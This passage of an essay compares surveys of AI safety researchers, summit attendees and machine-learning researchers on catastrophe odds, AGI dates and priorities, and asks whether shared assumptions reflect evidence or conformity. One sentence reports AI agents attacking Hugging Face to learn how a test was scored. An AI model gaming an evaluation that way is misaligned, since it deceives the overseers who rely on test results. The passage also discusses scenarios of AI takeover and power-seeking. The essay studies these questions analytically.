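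Comparing two groups on the same question is fairer. The table uses the December 2024 risk quartiles that Hanania reports for machine-learning researchers. Its dates come from the 2023 survey of the same profession, and a commenter read them off a chart.

| Middle half of answers | 2026 summit attendees | Machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, as a percentage | 14% to 50% | 1% to 25% |
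| Width in log odds | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Date of AGI or full automation | 2031 to 2036 | about 2045 to after 2120 |
| Width in years | 5 | over 75 |

The summit attendees' risk estimates are spread about half as widely as the machine-learning researchers' in log odds, but more widely in percentage points. Their dates are spread about one-fifteenth as widely. The latest date anyone at the summit gave was roughly the 25th percentile of the machine-learning researchers' dates.

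Some of this contrast comes from differences between the questions. The researchers' dates combine answers about machines doing every task with answers about machines taking over every occupation, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends. The two wordings produced dates 56 years apart in the 2024 survey, and according to Portfolio the organisers aren't sure why. The summit's question was about jobs, so the researchers' date for occupations, 2098, is arguably the closer comparison, but the summit's question left out the hardest tenth of jobs. Some attendees said their dates would have been even earlier if the question had excluded physical work, because they expect robots to lag behind.

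One commenter thought the lower threshold explained most of the narrowing. Another attributed it mainly to who had answered, which seems more likely given the size of the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI experts may overrepresent people optimistic about the field's potential, and a summit on existential risk presumably selects much more strongly for people who expect near dates.

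Influence could also have narrowed the range of dates, since people in the wider community say they defer to a few forecasters on timelines. A possible sign of this is that respondents' dates varied slightly less than their own uncertainty. The median date was 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance, a gap of three years. The lower quartile of the 50% dates was 2031, only two years before the median. This is weak evidence, because two people with exactly the same understanding of AI progress would give the same date and still be unsure how events will turn out. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI to advance very fast, still gave a 10% chance in early 2026 that superintelligence would not arrive before 2195.

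Some people who don't fear catastrophe also expect near dates, however. Respondents in the national security survey mentioned earlier had a median of 2032, though most of them thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 very unlikely. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* uses an axis that ends in 2046 to chart forecasts by Kokotajlo and Bengio alongside those of Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who reject the case for doom. People can evidently share the assumption about dates without it leading them to any particular p(doom).

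### Which danger matters most

The summit attendees also agreed about priorities, but not the ones the third assumption would suggest. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they wanted slightly less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Asked to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

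Attendees who gave these answers may still have seen misaligned AI as the main danger, because the question was about where to add resources. At least one respondent said they had answered based on what seemed most neglected. Someone could think misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk but already receives most of the money.

The critic who called the survey an echo chamber suspected that popular memos had promoted the concern about people seizing power. But other groups share it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and concentration of power was one of the two concerns that came up most often. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of risk. When they named their top three,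 power centralisation came second at 23.5%, just behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The panel answered in late 2025, before the summit. So the memos may have strengthened the concern among attendees, but they probably didn't create it.

The MIT experts were also far from agreeing on a main danger. Even the leading risk received only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if every expert had picked three at random. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 46% of machine-learning researchers rated powerful AI with badly chosen goals a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI making it easier to spread false information.

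Safety researchers have disagreed about the danger for years. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, so the answers should be close to independent impressions. Alex Turner, one of the two interviewees who rejected the story of a misaligned AI takeover, argued that language models had not turned out to be literal-minded genies that misread every request. He thought that if an AI took over, it would be because a human had told it to.

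Other interviewees worried about different things. Nora Belrose gave AI takeover about a 1% chance and permanent, extreme inequality about 5%. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that the economy might never recover. Four people leaned towards thinking that events would be too complicated for any simple story.

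The newer interviews by Field and colleagues show more agreement about the next few years than about what follows. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They expected AI agents to progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that explosive growth would follow. People who shared an expectation about automation could therefore hold quite different views of the danger.

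### A category with room for almost everything

People at both ends share the fourth assumption, that existential catastrophe is the right thing to estimate, partly because the category is so broad. It covers extinction, Belrose's permanent inequality if that drastically limits humanity's future, and a future Daniel Filan described to the interviewer, in which AI systems run the world and leave humans something like a wildlife preserve in Australia. People who expect these outcomes can all accept the category while agreeing on little about what the catastrophe would look like.

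Even people with low estimates tend to worry about outcomes that count as existential risks. A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, with perhaps another 8% for people using AI to do so. He thought humanity stood to lose more through futures that merely fall short of what they could have been. The usual definition of existential risk includes such a shortfall if it is drastic and permanent.

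The MIT panel defined a catastrophe very differently, as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030. A safety researcher who puts existential risk at 5% might agree with many of those judgments, since almost none of these catastrophes would permanently limit humanity's future.

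Choosing the larger threshold affects whom researchers work with, because it gives them a reason not to listen to a neighbouring field. Two interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that people in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss those who study discrimination and the concentration of power on the grounds that extinction matters vastly more.

### Does shared framing show conformity?

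Critics can use these assumptions to restate the charge of conformity. Researchers may estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe independently but get their idea of which catastrophe to look for from the same few writers. The spread measures only their disagreement about likelihood, so an error in the shared idea would leave it unchanged.

The interviewees who complained about a lack of independent thinking said some people too readily adopt the views of a small elite such as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom. But in published lists, Christiano's estimate is 46% and Yudkowsky's is near certainty. If half the field deferred to Christiano and half to Yudkowsky, the estimates would be far apart even though everyone had borrowed both their number and their framing.

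Every science relies on shared concepts. Climate scientists disagree about climate sensitivity, but nobody calls them conformists for all using the concept, and without it they couldn't tell that they disagreed. This comparison only partly answers the worry about conformity in AI safety, because climate scientists can test their concepts against temperature records, while nobody has observed an existential catastrophe.

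The shared assumptions may also be true, though some have good evidence behind them and others have much less. Researchers agree that AI agents can pursue goals in ways nobody intended, and they can now point to the agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. That attack doesn't establish that such agents could take over the world. On that larger claim, Lawfare considers Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions.

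A third reply is that people who reject the assumptions often don't call themselves safety researchers. A commenter on the 2026 survey pointed out that those who worry about today's harms and doubt that AGI is imminent tend to call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Suppose 100 people study the harms of AI, 60 of them think AGI is near, and only those 60 call themselves safety researchers. A survey of safety researchers would find complete agreement that AGI is near, even if all 100 had reached their views independently. This is a good defence against the charge of conformity, but it also means that the agreement is no evidence that AGI is near, because it results from who uses the label.

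Hadfield argued in her interview that many safety researchers assume there is a set of "human values" everyone could agree on, because the idea seems like common sense. Social scientists, she said, would see norms and values as the product of how people interact, not as a fixed list. The researchers' assumption is a better candidate for a real convention. Someone at 5% may think it easy to give AI these values and someone at 95% may think it nearly impossible, but you couldn't tell from their estimates that both assume the values exist.

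### Telling evidence from convention

If people hold an assumption because of evidence, they should change it when the evidence changes. Forecast dates offer a way to check this, because a purely conventional forecast, such as "AI is always 20 years away", would stay the same number of years away. In 2016, machine-learning researchers forecast that machines would outperform people at every task in 45 years, and in 2024 they forecast 18 years. The passing of time accounts for only eight years of that 27-year drop. Progress in AI is the most natural explanation for the rest of the drop, though the researchers could also have been responding to one another.

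The Forecasting Research Institute questions its panel of experts every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026. No comparable series exists for safety researchers. Repeating the questions with the panel's safety researchers, and asking what had changed their minds, would help show whether they were responding to evidence or imitating others.

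Another sign of convention is that people keep a conclusion after giving up their original reasons for it. Many people first expected AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Jamie Bernardi, another of the 17 interviewees, suggested that today's systems may instead learn power-seeking from the human writing they train on. The new reason could be a good one, and scientists often keep a correct conclusion after finding a better argument for it. But if people would have kept the conclusion even if the first argument had failed, that argument wasn't why they held it. An interviewer could test this by asking people how much their risk estimate would fall if each reason turned out to be false.

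People who hold an assumption because of evidence should be able to explain it in some detail. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* often had to push interviewees to describe any concrete catastrophe, and sometimes settled for a plausible-sounding story. They may have been honestly uncertain about an unprecedented event. Some may also have been deferring without realising it, as one interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, said "lots of people" probably are.

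Waiting to see what happens is a slower test than it seems, even for forecasts of dates. Suppose one group expects a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and another by 2098, again with a constant chance each year. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, its absence will have been only about 2.4 times as likely on the second view as on the first. By the end of 2045, the latest date anyone at the summit gave, the ratio would be about 5.5. Someone who had been confident of the first view could reasonably still hold it, whether they had reached it themselves or only held it because their colleagues did.
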